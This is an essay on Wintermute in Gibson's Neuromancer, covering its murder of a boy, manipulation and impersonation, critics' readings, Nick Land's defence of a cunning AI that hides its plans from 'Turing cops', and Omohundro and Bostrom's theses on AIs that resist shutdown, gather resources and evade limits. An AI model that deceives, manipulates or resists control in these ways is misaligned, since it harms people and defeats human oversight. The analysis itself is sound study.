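By this time Wintermute has killed a child, the boy it used to hide the Chubb key. Molly finds the key in chapter 15, in the fifth drawer of a steel tool cabinet, behind the glove of a heavy vacuum suit. She tells Case what Wintermute did once the key was in place: "Then he killed him, the boy who'd brought it here. Kid was eight."

Molly repeats the accusation in chapter 23 as she fits the key into the lock, this time saying that Wintermute killed "the little kid who put it there". Her wording leaves little doubt that Wintermute killed the boy, but it doesn't reveal how, who the boy was, or what Wintermute told him to get him to carry the key. Molly says that somebody lost the key twenty years ago, but the killing could have come somewhat later. Two drawers above the key, she sees a small brown object that looks like a human finger bone, which Gibson leaves unexplained.

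Molly heard the story from Wintermute, and nobody else confirms it. Wintermute could be lying, but it has no obvious reason to invent the murder of a child, and the key is where it said it would be. 3Jane had believed that no duplicate existed. She had her bodyguard, Hideo, search her dead father's belongings for the original, but he couldn't find it.

Molly also says that Wintermute had no real power then, beyond using the villa's security and custodial systems to track where things were. This makes the murder more disturbing than the deaths on the bridge. The agents were armed and about to stop the run, while the boy had done what Wintermute wanted and died because he might one day have mentioned it.

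### Who killed Ashpool

Responsibility for Ashpool's death is harder to assign. In chapter 15 he is already dying of an overdose when Molly finds him, and she shoots a poisoned dart through his closed eyelid. In chapter 17 Wintermute tells Case that 3Jane basically killed her father by tampering with the program that controlled his frozen sleep. Ashpool thought he was killing himself, and Molly thinks she did it. Wintermute also admits it gave 3Jane "the odd hint, a little of the old how-to". 3Jane confirms this in chapter 19, when she says she had help from a ghost.

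LitCharts reads Ashpool's death as Wintermute's revenge for his killing Marie-France and ending her plan. Wintermute certainly had a part in the death, and it speaks of the old man with disgust. But it never mentions revenge, and it had a more practical reason to want him gone. Ashpool had woken up and promised the family's computers that he would deal with their mad AIs. 3Jane seems to have had her own reasons for wanting him gone, and Wintermute only had to show her how to do it.

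### Riviera changes sides

Riviera does the first part of his job by charming 3Jane, getting himself invited into the villa and persuading her to let Molly through the gate. In chapter 18 Molly finds out that he has let her walk into a trap. He tells her that 3Jane knows the code but that neither Molly nor Wintermute will get it. He calls this decision wholly gratuitous, but he also expects to gain from it. He says that 3Jane has designs on the family empire, that two insane AIs would only be in the way, and that he means to stay and help her. With even less reason, he then smashes a crystal glass into one of Molly's lens implants. When 3Jane asks him why, he says he wanted to see if they would break.

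Riviera's betrayal can't have surprised Wintermute much, since it had his file and its plan allowed for a betrayal. It tells Case that Molly was supposed to get Riviera out of the way as soon as she reached 3Jane's rooms. It had already encouraged her hatred of him so that she would want to. It expected him to be gone before his treachery could matter, but it misjudged how soon he would act. It had also told Riviera about the password, so he knew exactly what to withhold.

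Molly had taken better precautions against Riviera. In chapter 7, after reading his file, she talks about buying "special insurance", and chapter 22 explains what she meant. She had his dealer in Istanbul make up a contaminated batch of meperidine that destroys cells in the part of the brain that controls movement. The effect is like Parkinson's disease, and she expects him to freeze up in another twelve hours. The crew has been supplying his drugs, so he has been injecting the poison himself. Nothing suggests that Wintermute asked her to do this.

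3Jane has known about the damage since her staff scanned him on arrival, but she apparently never told him. By chapter 19 she finds him boring.

### Molly's leg

Molly broke her leg stealing the Flatline, and the route through the villa ruins it. Wintermute sends a small spider-shaped drone to lead her up a ladder inside a narrow metal shaft that seems to have no top. "Nobody told me about this part," she says in chapter 16. More than two and a half hours later, she sits down and admits to Case over the simstim link that she hadn't expected a climb like that and that her painkillers are wearing off. She asks Case to tell Riviera, if she dies first, that she was the one who killed him.

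In chapter 18, Molly goes down the stairs into 3Jane's apartment and sees a boy on a diving board, a girl with a wineglass, and Ashpool's corpse in a chair. She throws a grenade into the pool as the boy dives and fires a burst of darts into Ashpool, but both targets are Riviera's projections. Her leg gives way before she can correct the mistake, so the real Hideo doesn't have to touch her.

Wintermute had spent years following a lost key around the villa, but it apparently gave little thought to whether Molly could manage the climb with a broken leg. It appears on a monitor in Maelcum's tug and tells Case and Maelcum to go in after her. Case, almost gleeful, points out that they can't, because Armitage's yacht is holding the tug and Wintermute wrecked the controls for the yacht's grapples when it killed Armitage. Maelcum gently reminds him that a tug is built to tow things, and the tug drags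 the yacht to a private dock. Wintermute gets them inside by showing the attendant a fake video of 3Jane's brother, 8Jean, who is due that evening.

The real 8Jean has been in Australia on business, and the Flatline bets that Wintermute arranged for him to be needed there. His ship is due at nine, half an hour after the icebreaker should finish, so Wintermute seems to have planned at least this part with some care.

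Molly is still alive when the rescue party finds her because 3Jane, a bored heiress, has taken a liking to her, not because of anything Wintermute does. Riviera wants to kill Molly, but 3Jane decides she doesn't want him to. 3Jane bandages Molly's eye, tells her about Marie-France, and has Hideo threaten Riviera when he interrupts. She says it might be fun to nurse Molly back to health.

### The beach

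In chapter 20 the spider drone brings Case and Maelcum to the villa's library, where the Finn's face on a monitor tells Case to plug his deck into the wall. The drone climbs Case's leg and pinches him. He breaks it against the wall, and the face tells him to forget about it. Case plugs in and finds himself alone on a grey beach.

Neuromancer created the face. Case later realises that the pinching was Wintermute trying to warn him. Wintermute had told him in chapter 14 that its other half was on to them, so it knew an attempt like this was likely. It recognised the trap in time but could warn him only through a drone the size of a baseball. Wintermute had also spent days getting Case used to taking instructions from it while it wore other people's faces, and Neuromancer could wear those faces just as easily.

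Case walks along the beach until he sees a fire in a concrete bunker, where Linda Lee is living on ration packets that wash up in the seaweed. He knows none of it is real. He accuses Neuromancer aloud, refuses her food and her embrace, and sits up all night by the door. The next day he eats, and that night he sleeps with her. She tells him about a city down the shore. She once walked towards it all day, and it shrank as she got closer until it was the bunker again.

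Linda is well-chosen bait for Case, and Neuromancer seems to have gone to some trouble to get her. In chapter 23 it tells Case that it didn't kill her but saw her death coming and brought her into itself, hoping to bring him there as well. According to LitCharts' *Chapter 23*, both AIs could surely have prevented the death, since they had seen the patterns that led to it. This is fair to say of Neuromancer, which copied Linda when it might have warned her. The charge against Wintermute is weaker, because Neuromancer claims to read such patterns far better than Wintermute can.

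In chapter 21 Neuromancer appears as the boy and makes Case an open offer, more honest than anything Armitage told him in Chiba. It tells Case where he is, says that Linda doesn't know she is a ghost and that he wouldn't know either, and leaves the choice to him. The offer comes late, after his brain has shown no activity for some time.

Case gives Linda his jacket, because it gets cold there, and walks away with his eyes closed, following Maelcum's dub music. In the library, he has been dead for about five minutes. Maelcum wanted to pull out the plug, but Wintermute told him not to, and then to put his earphones on Case. Maelcum also stuck two of Case's drug patches on Case's wrist.

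Wintermute helped with the repair, using the music it had once used to win over the Zion elders. It needed somebody with hands to do it, and Maelcum was there only because he had disobeyed those elders and stayed. Case could hear the music and Linda at the same time, and he chose to leave without the music forcing him. Neuromancer regards this as the end of the contest. In chapter 23, it tells Case that Linda was its "last line of defense" and that he won when he walked away from her.

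### What Case says to 3Jane

3Jane can't be tricked into giving up the password, because she knows what it does and Riviera has told her what she stands to lose by saying it. Forcing her is also a problem, because Wintermute cannot know the word and so presumably couldn't warn the crew if she gave a false one. Wintermute tells Case that it originally planned for Molly to talk the word out of her. When that fails, it tells Case to get the word but doesn't suggest how.

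Case starts well, mostly by luck. In chapter 22 Hideo wounds and disarms Maelcum, and Riviera is ready to kill them both. Case talks to gain time. He tells 3Jane that the two AIs are about to fight, that he has met Neuromancer, and that it keeps recorded people on a beach with a bunker. She steps forward and asks him to describe it. The beach is in Morocco, where her mother, Marie-France, camped alone one summer as a girl and worked out the basis of her philosophy. 3Jane has her mother's diaries but has never fully understood her, and Case has just been inside one of her mother's memories. By trapping him there, Neuromancer gave him something to tell 3Jane that she badly wants to hear.

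Riviera, losing his audience, tries to shoot Case. Hideo throws a piece of broken arrow into Riviera's hand, and Riviera blinds him with lasers built into his own chest. 3Jane explains that Hideo practises in the dark. Riviera runs, Hideo goes after him with his bow, and Maelcum gets his shotgun back.

The crew then take 3Jane up to the locked room at gunpoint. In the elevator Case keeps the safety on because he is terrified of hurting her. She knows this, grins, and presses herself against him. In chapter 23 Molly puts her hands around 3Jane's throat and tells her to give the head the code. Case sees through Molly's eyes that 3Jane is shivering with fear and longing. He pulls off his electrodes and screams that she wants it. The threat is useless because dying like her mother appeals to 3Jane at least as much as it scares her.

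Case then shouts at 3Jane, asking what will ever change for her if she refuses. He says she will end up like her father, tearing everything down and building the walls back tighter. He admits that he has "no idea at all what'll happen if Wintermute wins", but says it will change something.

Molly threatens 3Jane, while Case describes what 3Jane will do to herself if nobody stops her. LitCharts calls his speech a threat to leave her trapped in Straylight forever. Case has some evidence for what he says, since 3Jane has knocked down much of the maze she inherited to make her apartment, and earlier that day he saw whole corridors that somebody had stripped back to steel. He is frantic and certainly working on her fears, so the speech is partly manipulation, but he also gives her a reason that is probably true and admits how little he knows. It is the most honest offer anyone working for Wintermute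 makes in the book. In *William Gibson*, a chapter-by-chapter guide to the novel, Brians (2016) asks students how the novel departs from classic science fiction, in which an independent hero often solves problems affecting vast numbers of people. One answer is that Case, when everything depends on him, can't say whether he is solving a problem or causing one.

3Jane goes limp and talks about the Ducal Palace at Mantua, where the court dwarfs lived in a series of smaller and smaller rooms. She says she might aspire to that, but her family has already built a grander version. Then she says, "Take your word, thief."

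She doesn't explain further, but her answer takes up Case's point about the walls, which suggests that this point moved her. "Thief" also recalls her story in chapter 18 about letting a handsome burglar into the villa to annoy her relatives. He stole this same jewelled head, so handing the family's secret to another thief is in character. Wintermute also deserves some of the credit. In chapter 24 Case pictures it as a ghost whispering to her when she was a child, gradually turning her away from what her rank required. If he is right, it had been preparing her to say yes since before it recruited anybody else. But it couldn't say what persuaded her, and it hadn't told Case what to say.

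According to Molly, 3Jane didn't seem to care much afterwards. She waved goodbye with the broken drone on her shoulder and said she had to go and meet one of her brothers.

### The merger

Case gets the password from 3Jane by promising her that something will change. She sings its three notes as he drives the icebreaker into the base of one of the towers in the family's system, and Wintermute and Neuromancer merge. In chapter 24 the merged AI appears on the wall screen of Case's hotel room and says, "I'm the matrix, Case." It calls itself the sum total of the works, the whole show, and says that Marie-France could never have imagined what it would be like. Case asks whether it is running the world now, and whether it is God. It replies, "Things aren't different. Things are things." It talks to its own kind and has found one other, in radio transmissions from the Centauri system recorded over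 eight years in the 1970s. Until the merger, it says, there was nobody to recognise them or to answer. Case throws a steel star into the screen, tells the AI that he doesn't need it, and goes back to work as a hacker.

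## What Gibson has said and how critics read Wintermute

In the 1980s, Gibson told the critic Larry McCaffery in *An Interview with William Gibson* that he had never had a clear idea of how the novel would end, "except they had to score big."

Terry Carr, an editor looking for promising newcomers, had asked Gibson for a novel, and Gibson agreed almost without thinking. He had published only a handful of stories, each of which took him about three months, and he felt he was still four or five years away from writing a book. He says "blind animal panic" got him started. He was so afraid of losing the reader's attention that he tried to put a hook on every page. He sent his publisher an outline under the working title *Jacked In*, but it evidently left much undecided.

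For *Neuromancer*, Gibson reused what had worked in his earlier stories, taking Molly from "Johnny Mnemonic" and the setting from "Burning Chrome". He put them in a heist plot because he knew he was inexperienced. In *The Art of Fiction No. 211*, a 2011 interview with The Paris Review, he describes this plot as an "utterly well-worn armature" that carries the reader through. He rewrote the first two-thirds of the book a dozen times, partly for style and partly to hide what he calls the shabbier coincidences. He told The Paris Review that when he finished, he didn't care what the book meant and wasn't sure it made sense as a story.

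This history matters for Wintermute because a heist story usually has a similar character, a wealthy client with a reason to stay hidden who recruits specialists and finds a way to control each of them. A human mastermind could do nearly everything Wintermute does to Case in Chiba. Wintermute can also help a writer hide coincidences, since an AI that has spent decades quietly arranging events can explain almost any stroke of luck. Gibson doesn't say he used it this way, but 8Jean's convenient business trip to Australia looks like an example.

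Wintermute manipulates Case with an image that Gibson took from his own life. Gibson once destroyed a large wasps' nest without knowing what was inside, and the wasps stung him several times. He gave the experience to Case, who dreams about it in chapter 10 and sees the Tessier-Ashpool logo on the side of the nest. In chapter 14 Wintermute explains that the nest resembles what the family wanted to become. It has noticed that Case is starting to hate it, which it thinks is good, but it tells him to "hate them instead." This scene, one of the clearest cases of manipulation in the novel, probably came from Gibson's search for a way to use the nest. He told McCaffery that he generally works by coming across a strong image and rewriting until he has tied it to everything else.

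He also told McCaffery that a book feels strange to him because of its "gratuitous moves", the odd details that serve no purpose. Gibson put Marcel Duchamp's *Large Glass* in the Tessier-Ashpools' library, where it gathers dust, because he liked the piece. Riviera says in chapter 18 that Wintermute can't account for a gratuitous act. If he is right, Wintermute is bad at predicting the thing Gibson most enjoyed putting in the book. Gibson doesn't make this connection, and it may be another accident.

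Gibson has said very little directly about Wintermute. He and McCaffery discuss the novel at length without mentioning the AI. He told Spin that on a visit to Tokyo he kept meeting members of an industrial rock band called Wintermute, who ducked out of the shadows to hand him demo tapes. He found it weird, but he didn't say where he got the name or what he thought the AI wanted.

He has said more about other names. He chose "cyberspace" after trying "infospace" and "dataspace", because he liked how it felt in the mouth. He describes "neuromancer" as a booby-trapped compound that leaves the reader slightly unsettled, the sort of word that would earn an advertising copywriter a generous reward. If he chose "Wintermute" for its sound and effect too, critics should be careful about reading the character's traits into "winter" and "mute".

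### Why Gibson doesn't call it a forecast

Gibson didn't know that computers had disk drives when he wrote the novel. He found out when he bought an Apple II and rang the shop to ask what was making the noise. He told McCaffery that he had expected "some exotic crystaline thing" and was disappointed to find a small spinning mechanism like an old record player. He had picked up the phrase "virus program" from talking to a woman who used to operate computers at the Pentagon. While trying to explain it to McCaffery, he broke off to say that he obviously had no grasp of how computers worked.

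Gibson says the computers in his books are "simply a metaphor for human memory", and that he wanted to explore how memory makes people who they are and how easily it can be revised. The novel does this through Armitage's overwritten past, the Flatline's forgetfulness and the dead people whose memories Neuromancer stores. This interest in memory may have shaped the two AIs more than any opinion he had about machines.

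Gibson has rejected the role of prophet for decades. He told McCaffery that he wasn't trying to make specific predictions, but wanted a fictional setting in which to look at the "very mixed blessings of technology". He told The Paris Review that the record of futurism in science fiction is "actually quite shabby", and that novels about imaginary futures are really about the time when they were written. In a 2004 introduction to Neuromancer, he credited much of the novel's long life to his almost perfect ignorance of the technology.

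In a *Time* interview, *Sci-Fi Novelist William Gibson on the Invention of the Term "Cyberspace"*, Kluger (2020) asked Gibson what he had got wrong. Gibson mentioned the lack of cell phones in *Neuromancer*, which he thought might lead a bright twelve-year-old to take the novel for a mystery about what had happened to them. He also said he had been unable to imagine the collapse of the Soviet Union. Kluger then asked whether he expected a world partly populated by AIs like Eunice, the intelligent digital assistant in his novel *Agency*. Gibson wasn't sure, and pointed out that people who know a lot about AI disagree. He mentioned the idea that a sentient AI would more likely be a heavily modified human mind in a living body. He said his own Eunice-like characters express a longing for a better Siri or Alexa.

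Vaca jokingly proposes moving *Neuromancer* to the nonfiction shelf. That would credit Gibson with knowledge of the future that he says he never had, and he wasn't making a forecast.

The novel could still be right about something, because a writer who knows nothing about computers can think carefully about what a clever prisoner would do, and the answer may hold for prisoners of many kinds. But if Wintermute resembles any real system, Gibson's technical understanding can't be the reason. His testimony also calls for some caution, because he gave all these interviews after the book had made him famous as a visionary, a label he might have wanted to play down. He also warned The Paris Review that writers are unreliable witnesses about their influences.

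### Demons, gods and Babylon

Gibson's characters often use religious words when they talk about the AIs. Neuromancer and one of the Turing agents both speak of demons. In chapter 14 Wintermute compares itself and its twin to burning bushes, like the one from which God speaks to Moses in Exodus. Friesen (2007), in *The Creation and Dissolution of Binaries in William Gibson's Neuromancer*, a master's project at the University of Saskatchewan, uses the Rastafarians of Zion to interpret this vocabulary. They are the only people in the novel with a working theology, so she treats their two main terms, Babylon and Zion, as a moral guide. In Rastafarian thought, Babylon means the people who enslaved Africans. Zion is literally Ethiopia and, more broadly, freedom.

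The Tessier-Ashpools make a convincing Babylon. Friesen takes the critic Northrop Frye's list of demonic images, which includes cannibalism, incest, the tyrant and the labyrinth, and finds all of them in or around the family. By this measure, the family is much more demonic than the machines it owns. Ashpool rules by freezing and thawing his relatives, and he has killed both his wife and a cloned daughter he slept with. The family's villa is a maze. The cannibalism appears in a hologram Riviera makes for 3Jane, in which children eat a soldier.

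The AIs are harder to place. Babylon made them, and Maelcum, on his way into the villa, calls the whole affair "Babylon fightin' Babylon". But they are also captives, and Friesen reads the Flatline's remark about "hard-wired shackles" as an allusion to slavery. She cites David Mead, who argued in 1991 that this confinement makes the AIs significant protagonists. She concludes that the AIs fit neither category, and that Gibson sets up the opposition between Babylon and Zion to break it down.

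She also suggests that "demon" should sometimes be read as "daemon", a guiding spirit. In chapter 15, Wintermute steers Molly through the villa with words in her field of vision. It tells her to go left, and when she goes right, it warns her of danger and tells her to go back. She ignores it and finds Ashpool. Wintermute is looking after her, though it needs her alive to finish the job.

Friesen's defence of Wintermute does not easily account for its murder of the eight-year-old who hid the key. She proposes that Wintermute was so desperate to get away from Babylon that it would do terrible things, and she compares the murder to Psalm 137, in which the exiles bless whoever dashes Babylon's infants against the rocks. But the psalm is about revenge on an enemy's children, and nothing in the novel indicates that this boy belonged to the family. He had been helping Wintermute, which, by Molly's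 account, killed him to keep a secret.

She also writes that when the AIs impersonate people, "they are not doing so in order to deceive." This is fair for most of Wintermute's talks with Case, who usually knows he is talking to Wintermute. It doesn't fit the fake video of 8Jean that Wintermute shows to a dock attendant, or the voice from nowhere that gave the Zion elders a prophecy.

Friesen ends by comparing the AIs to gods whose motives nobody can understand. He gives up too early, because Wintermute says plainly that it wants the merger, even though it can't say why, and a reader can follow nearly every step it takes to get there. According to Friesen, the critic Randy Schroeder found in 1994 that readers tended either to treat the AIs as supernatural or to dismiss them as software following its original programming. The second view is close to what Case believes by chapter 24, and readers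 who come to the book from AI safety tend to start from it. But it seems wrong to dismiss Wintermute on those grounds, since that would mean someone's old instructions led to at least five deaths.

### A planet that thinks

In *Cyberpunk's not dead*, a thesis at Birkbeck, University of London, Yadav (2023) also takes the spiritual language seriously, but looks for its source in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. Teilhard thought evolution had a direction. Matter had produced life, which had covered the earth with a biosphere, and human thought was now forming a further layer, which he called the noosphere. As people became more closely connected, their minds would converge, ending in a final unity with God that he called the Omega Point.

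Yadav sees the merger of Wintermute and Neuromancer as the moment when the noosphere takes physical form. The merged AI tells Case that it is the matrix, and a self-aware network that covers the planet is very close to what Teilhard had in mind. The AI has also found another of its kind near Centauri, which Yadav reads as a hint that such minds will keep meeting and combining until intelligence fills the universe.

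The best evidence for Yadav's reading is Marie-France's wish to shed most individual consciousness, which Yadav connects with Teilhard's belief that evolution would carry humanity past the separate individual. Marie-France probably built Wintermute's compulsion, so her philosophy is the closest thing the novel has to an explanation of what Wintermute does. Yadav gives that philosophy more attention than most readers do.

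The match isn't exact, however. Teilhard insisted that union would make people more fully themselves, while Marie-France wanted them to be less themselves. No human minds join the merged AI, either.

Yadav also offers an explanation for why Wintermute picked Case over healthier hackers, a question the novel leaves open. In chapter 1 Case misses the "bodiless exultation" of cyberspace and feels trapped in his flesh. Yadav argues that Wintermute recognised in Case a longing to get beyond the self and expected him to sympathise with its own wish to be free. Yadav also cites Teilhard's worry that people might lose their "zest for living", a loss that describes Case in Chiba quite well.

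But Case's employer would have had less need for the fifteen sacs of poison if it had been counting on his sympathy. Case also turns down transcendence when Neuromancer offers it to him on the beach. When he sleeps with Linda there in chapter 20, he rediscovers "the meat, the flesh the cowboys mocked", and it matters to him. He has no use for the merged AI either. He might have wanted union with something larger in chapter 1, but he seems to have lost interest by the end.

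In the two sequels, *Count Zero* (1986) and *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988), the unified mind breaks into fragments that move around cyberspace presenting themselves as loa, the spirits of Haitian vodou. Some critics see this as a decline. Yadav argues that it is the next stage, because in Teilhard's scheme a mind that comes to know itself gives rise to new personalities. This reading is ingenious, but it counts both the AI's unification and its breakup as support for the theory, so it is hard to think of an ending that would have counted against it.

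Another reason for doubt is that Gibson, by his own account, didn't know what would happen at the end beyond a big score, so he is unlikely to have been following a plan for the spiritual evolution of the cosmos. Yadav's argument can still hold, since he mostly claims that the trilogy and Teilhard's ideas converge. Gibson and Teilhard were both imagining what would happen if everyone's thoughts ended up in one place, and they may have arrived at similar pictures independently.

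### The crew as contract workers

A third group of critics pays more attention to how the characters earn a living. In the early 1990s Pam Rosenthal argued that the novel was about work after Fordism, the system of steady jobs in large industrial firms that was breaking down in the 1970s and 1980s. Gibson's criminals have no steady employer and sell their skills one job at a time, and the companies in the background treat them as one more tool. Caroline Alphin argued more harshly in 2021 that a human life in this world is worth whatever it is worth to an employer.

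The opening chapters fit this well. Once Case can't hack, he has nothing to sell, and in his first month on the streets of Chiba he kills three people over sums that would have seemed ridiculous to him a year earlier. Alphin reads the killings as an attempt to rebuild his human capital, the economists' term for the skills and health that let a person earn. Armitage then restores that capital and keeps a claim on it. The Flatline is an even clearer example, since Sense/Net owns his expertise outright and can still use it long after his death.

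Molly has also rented out her body. In chapter 11 she tells Case that she paid for her implants by working as a "meat puppet", a prostitute with a chip that switched off her awareness while customers used her body. Gibson took the phrase from a rock band's name he had seen in print. McCaffery suggested to him that it was the perfect metaphor for bodies that outside forces manipulate. The metaphor suits Armitage even better than Molly, because she eventually woke up and left the job, while he has no life outside his. Yadav quotes N. Katherine Hayles, who argues that once people treat bodies as information, they can sell them and also rebuild them to suit the market. The clinic in Chiba rebuilds Case in a similar way, but to suit a single client.

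Wintermute draws even Zion into its plan. Andrew Strombeck points out that Zion began as a labour protest and that its people are the only group in the novel who do manual work. Tom Moylan and Graham Murphy, whose companion to the novel appeared in 2024, both consider whether Zion offers an alternative to corporate rule and conclude that it becomes another part of the same network. The novelist Samuel R. Delany objected to Gibson's Rastafarians as a stereotype, a marginal group that Wintermute easily manipulates. He has a point about the stereotype, but Wintermute doesn't manipulate them so easily, since the elders doubt the voice from the start and eventually reject it.

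An economic reading helps explain why nobody on the crew insists on knowing what the job is for. Contract workers often don't know, and Molly's talk of professional pride fits a freelancer who takes the work seriously. The reading also suits the ending, where Case is still a contract worker after Wintermute has escaped its limits. He spends his pay on new organs, a new deck and a ticket home, and then, Gibson writes, "He found work."

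Wintermute is a poor fit for the capitalist in this reading. It uses money freely but has no interest in making a profit, and it gives away a medical program worth a fortune to get one hacker repaired. Case isn't an ordinary contractor either, because he would lose the use of his nervous system if he quit. The crew is only partly "disposable". Wintermute disposes of Armitage when he breaks down, but the merged AI pays the surviving specialists and treats them better than many employers would.

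### Taking Wintermute's side

Most critics who sympathise with Wintermute do so because it is a captive. Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, goes much further. He worked there with the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed philosophy with dance music, occultism and science fiction. Land held a version of what other writers later called accelerationism, the view that nobody should try to slow capitalism and technology down, but in his version humans are not the ones who benefit.

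In "Machinic Desire" (1993), Land describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself entirely from its enemy's resources. His essay "Meltdown" (1994) borrows directly from Gibson. In it, Land writes that an AI will come into existence as somebody's property, with the "Turing cops" already waiting, and will have to be cunning from the start.

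Land's picture could also describe Wintermute, which builds its escape out of what it finds around it, including the family's money, a resort's gardening robots and an officer the army had discarded. It also explains why Wintermute is dishonest. An intelligence that announced its plans would be destroyed, so any that survives will have hidden them. The Turing agents see this behavior as treachery, but Land, who is on the machine's side, thinks it is the only sensible way for such an intelligence to behave.

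He can hold this position partly because he has stopped asking how the process harms people. A reader who cheers for Wintermute has to do so despite how it treats an eight-year-old who did what it asked.

The novel also poses difficulties for Land's reading. Land's machine intelligence has no author and brings itself into existence, while Wintermute is carrying out what was probably a dead woman's design. The Tessier-Ashpools, its main obstacle, are a rich corporation that has withdrawn from the world, which makes them a strange fit for a story in which capital and AI are the same force. Wintermute can't simply overwhelm them, and its last step depends on a bored heiress agreeing to sing three notes. After the merger, the new mind wants somebody of its own kind to talk to and leaves human affairs much as they were, without the great rupture Land describes.

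Land later became a leading figure in the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic movement popular with some people in the technology industry. In *Sunday Pages*, an essay on the novel, Olear lists him with the blogger Curtis Yarvin and the biblical prophets among those who might write the future, and asks whether there might be wiser and more hopeful candidates. Olear hopes visionary fiction can offer such wisdom, but Land had already drawn his own ideas from the same novel, so reading it evidently does not prevent people from adopting views like his.

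### The television series

Apple TV has made a ten-part series of *Neuromancer*, with Gibson as an executive producer, but nobody outside the production can yet judge how it treats Wintermute. The makers showed a trailer at Comic-Con in July 2026 (J. Kim Murphy, 2026, *'Neuromancer' Trailer*), and the series is scheduled for release on January 22, 2027 (MacDonald, 2026, *Here's our first look at Apple TV's Neuromancer adaptation*).

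In the announced cast, Callum Turner plays Case, Briana Middleton plays Molly and Mark Strong plays Armitage. Clémence Poésy plays Marie-France, who is long dead when the novel opens and whom readers know almost entirely through other characters. If she has a substantial part, the series may show where Wintermute's compulsion came from, which Case can only guess at in the book. The main cast list has no actor for Wintermute, but that might mean very little, because a faithful version wouldn't need one. Wintermute could speak through André De Shields, who plays Julius Deane, and through the actors playing any other characters it imitates.

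A 2002 BBC radio version gave Wintermute its own actor, John Shrapnel. Listeners probably needed a voice they could recognise. But a steady voice gives Wintermute some of the personality it says it lacks in Gibson's novel, and anyone adapting the book has to decide how much personality to allow.

Viewers and critics will be able to check the series against the novel, just as they can check Friesen's claim about impersonation against the scene with the dock attendant. Such checks can often settle arguments about what Wintermute does and what reasons Gibson gives for it. But they can't establish whether a real AI with a goal it couldn't reach alone would behave like Wintermute, because Gibson decided how Wintermute behaves while trying to finish a thriller.

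## Wintermute and the theory of instrumental goals

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, thinks an AI could behave as badly as Wintermute without having a goal as unusual as merging with another AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, posted in 2007 and published in 2008, he argues that almost any advanced AI will tend to improve itself, protect its goals, defend itself and acquire resources, even if its designers gave it a harmless task. He calls these tendencies drives and expects them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

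His usual example is a chess robot. In a talk he gave in March 2008 and later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he points out that the robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so it will try to stop anyone from switching it off. It will also try to break into other computers and copy itself. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that the robot may kill a person who keeps trying to unplug it, because nothing in its goal "gives a negative weight to murder". It would do so without hatred, since its goal is only about chess.

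In the same post, Omohundro names trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways an AI might get resources that belong to others. Wintermute tries nearly all of them. It pays the Panther Moderns, manipulates Case, has the Flatline stolen from Sense/Net and kills the Turing agents. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro considers an AI whose designers have blocked it from changing itself, which is even closer to the novel. He expects it to treat the barriers as "problems to solve", perhaps by building proxy agents to do what it can't do itself. Wintermute uses human proxies, and Armitage is the only one it built.

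The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the theory of instrumental goals its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He separates an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He suggests five such goals: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he used both theses to argue that catastrophe might be the default result of building a superintelligent machine.

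Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that people don't have a drive to file their tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, illustrates the same point with airline passengers, who all bought tickets only because they wanted to go somewhere.

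Wintermute feels an inner pull to merge, which is why it compares itself to a salmon. It hasn't calculated that merging would help it do something else, so its best-known trait, the wish to escape its limits, is not an example of instrumental convergence. Omohundro's robot ends up wanting to be free of human control because that helps it play chess, whereas Wintermute wants the merger from the start because somebody, probably Marie-France, built that desire into it.

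Bostrom's paper describes three ways to predict what an AI will do. The first is to ask what its designers wanted, if they were competent enough to get it. The second is to look at the human mind it was copied from, if there was one, which would work for the Flatline, who says he responds like a human. The third is to work out what would be useful to an agent with almost any goal. The first method explains why Wintermute wants the merger, since Marie-France designed it to, and the third explains the money, the secrecy, the poison and the murders.

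### Wintermute and the predicted drives

Wintermute seeks resources, but with more restraint than the theory might suggest. Bostrom argues that even an agent with a small goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources indefinitely if doing so had no drawbacks, because it could use them to recheck its work repeatedly. Wintermute gathers what the run needs and uses it freely. Bostrom allows that agents with rivals of similar power, or without the technology to expand easily, may not find it worthwhile to accumulate more. Wintermute also has to avoid attention, and the clinic's patents show how easily one unusual transfer could draw notice.

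Technology is a simpler match. Wintermute has nerve-repair software three years ahead of the market and buys the best icebreaker it can find.

It is harder to say whether Wintermute wants greater intelligence as a means. The hardware shackles stop it from getting smarter, and it wants them cut. But Bostrom expects an agent to want intelligence so that it can reach its goal, and Wintermute gains the extra intelligence only when it reaches its goal and has nothing left to use it for. A smarter Wintermute would have planned the run better, and might have foreseen the trouble Molly's leg would give her on a ladder. Gibson never shows it trying to improve itself beforehand, though it may have had no way to with the shackles in place and the Registry watching.

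Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to study themselves closely, since a careless change to their own software could alter what they want. Wintermute has thought about its compulsion at length and still can't explain it. This doesn't really contradict the prediction, because the chess robot only needs to know that it wants to win at chess to protect that goal, not why anyone gave it the goal.

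Nobody in the novel tries to change Wintermute's goal, so the reader never learns whether Wintermute would protect it. Ashpool wants to deal with his mad AIs and the Registry would destroy them, but neither proposes giving Wintermute a different goal.

Of the instrumental goals, survival seems to fit Wintermute worst, since it works for decades towards an event that it expects to end it. This may count against the theory's list of goals, but not necessarily against the reasoning behind the list. In Bostrom's account, an agent that doesn't care about its own life still has a reason to survive, because it can then keep working for its goal. Omohundro (2016) includes the same condition in his summary in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, where the robot should avoid being turned off if that means no chess.

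Wintermute hides from the Registry because the merger won't happen if the Registry destroys it first. Once the merger happens, Wintermute no longer has that reason to survive. In Arbital's example, someone who watches a chess program guard its pawns might conclude that it has a drive to protect them, until it gives one up to reach checkmate. Wintermute likewise protects itself as a means to its goal.

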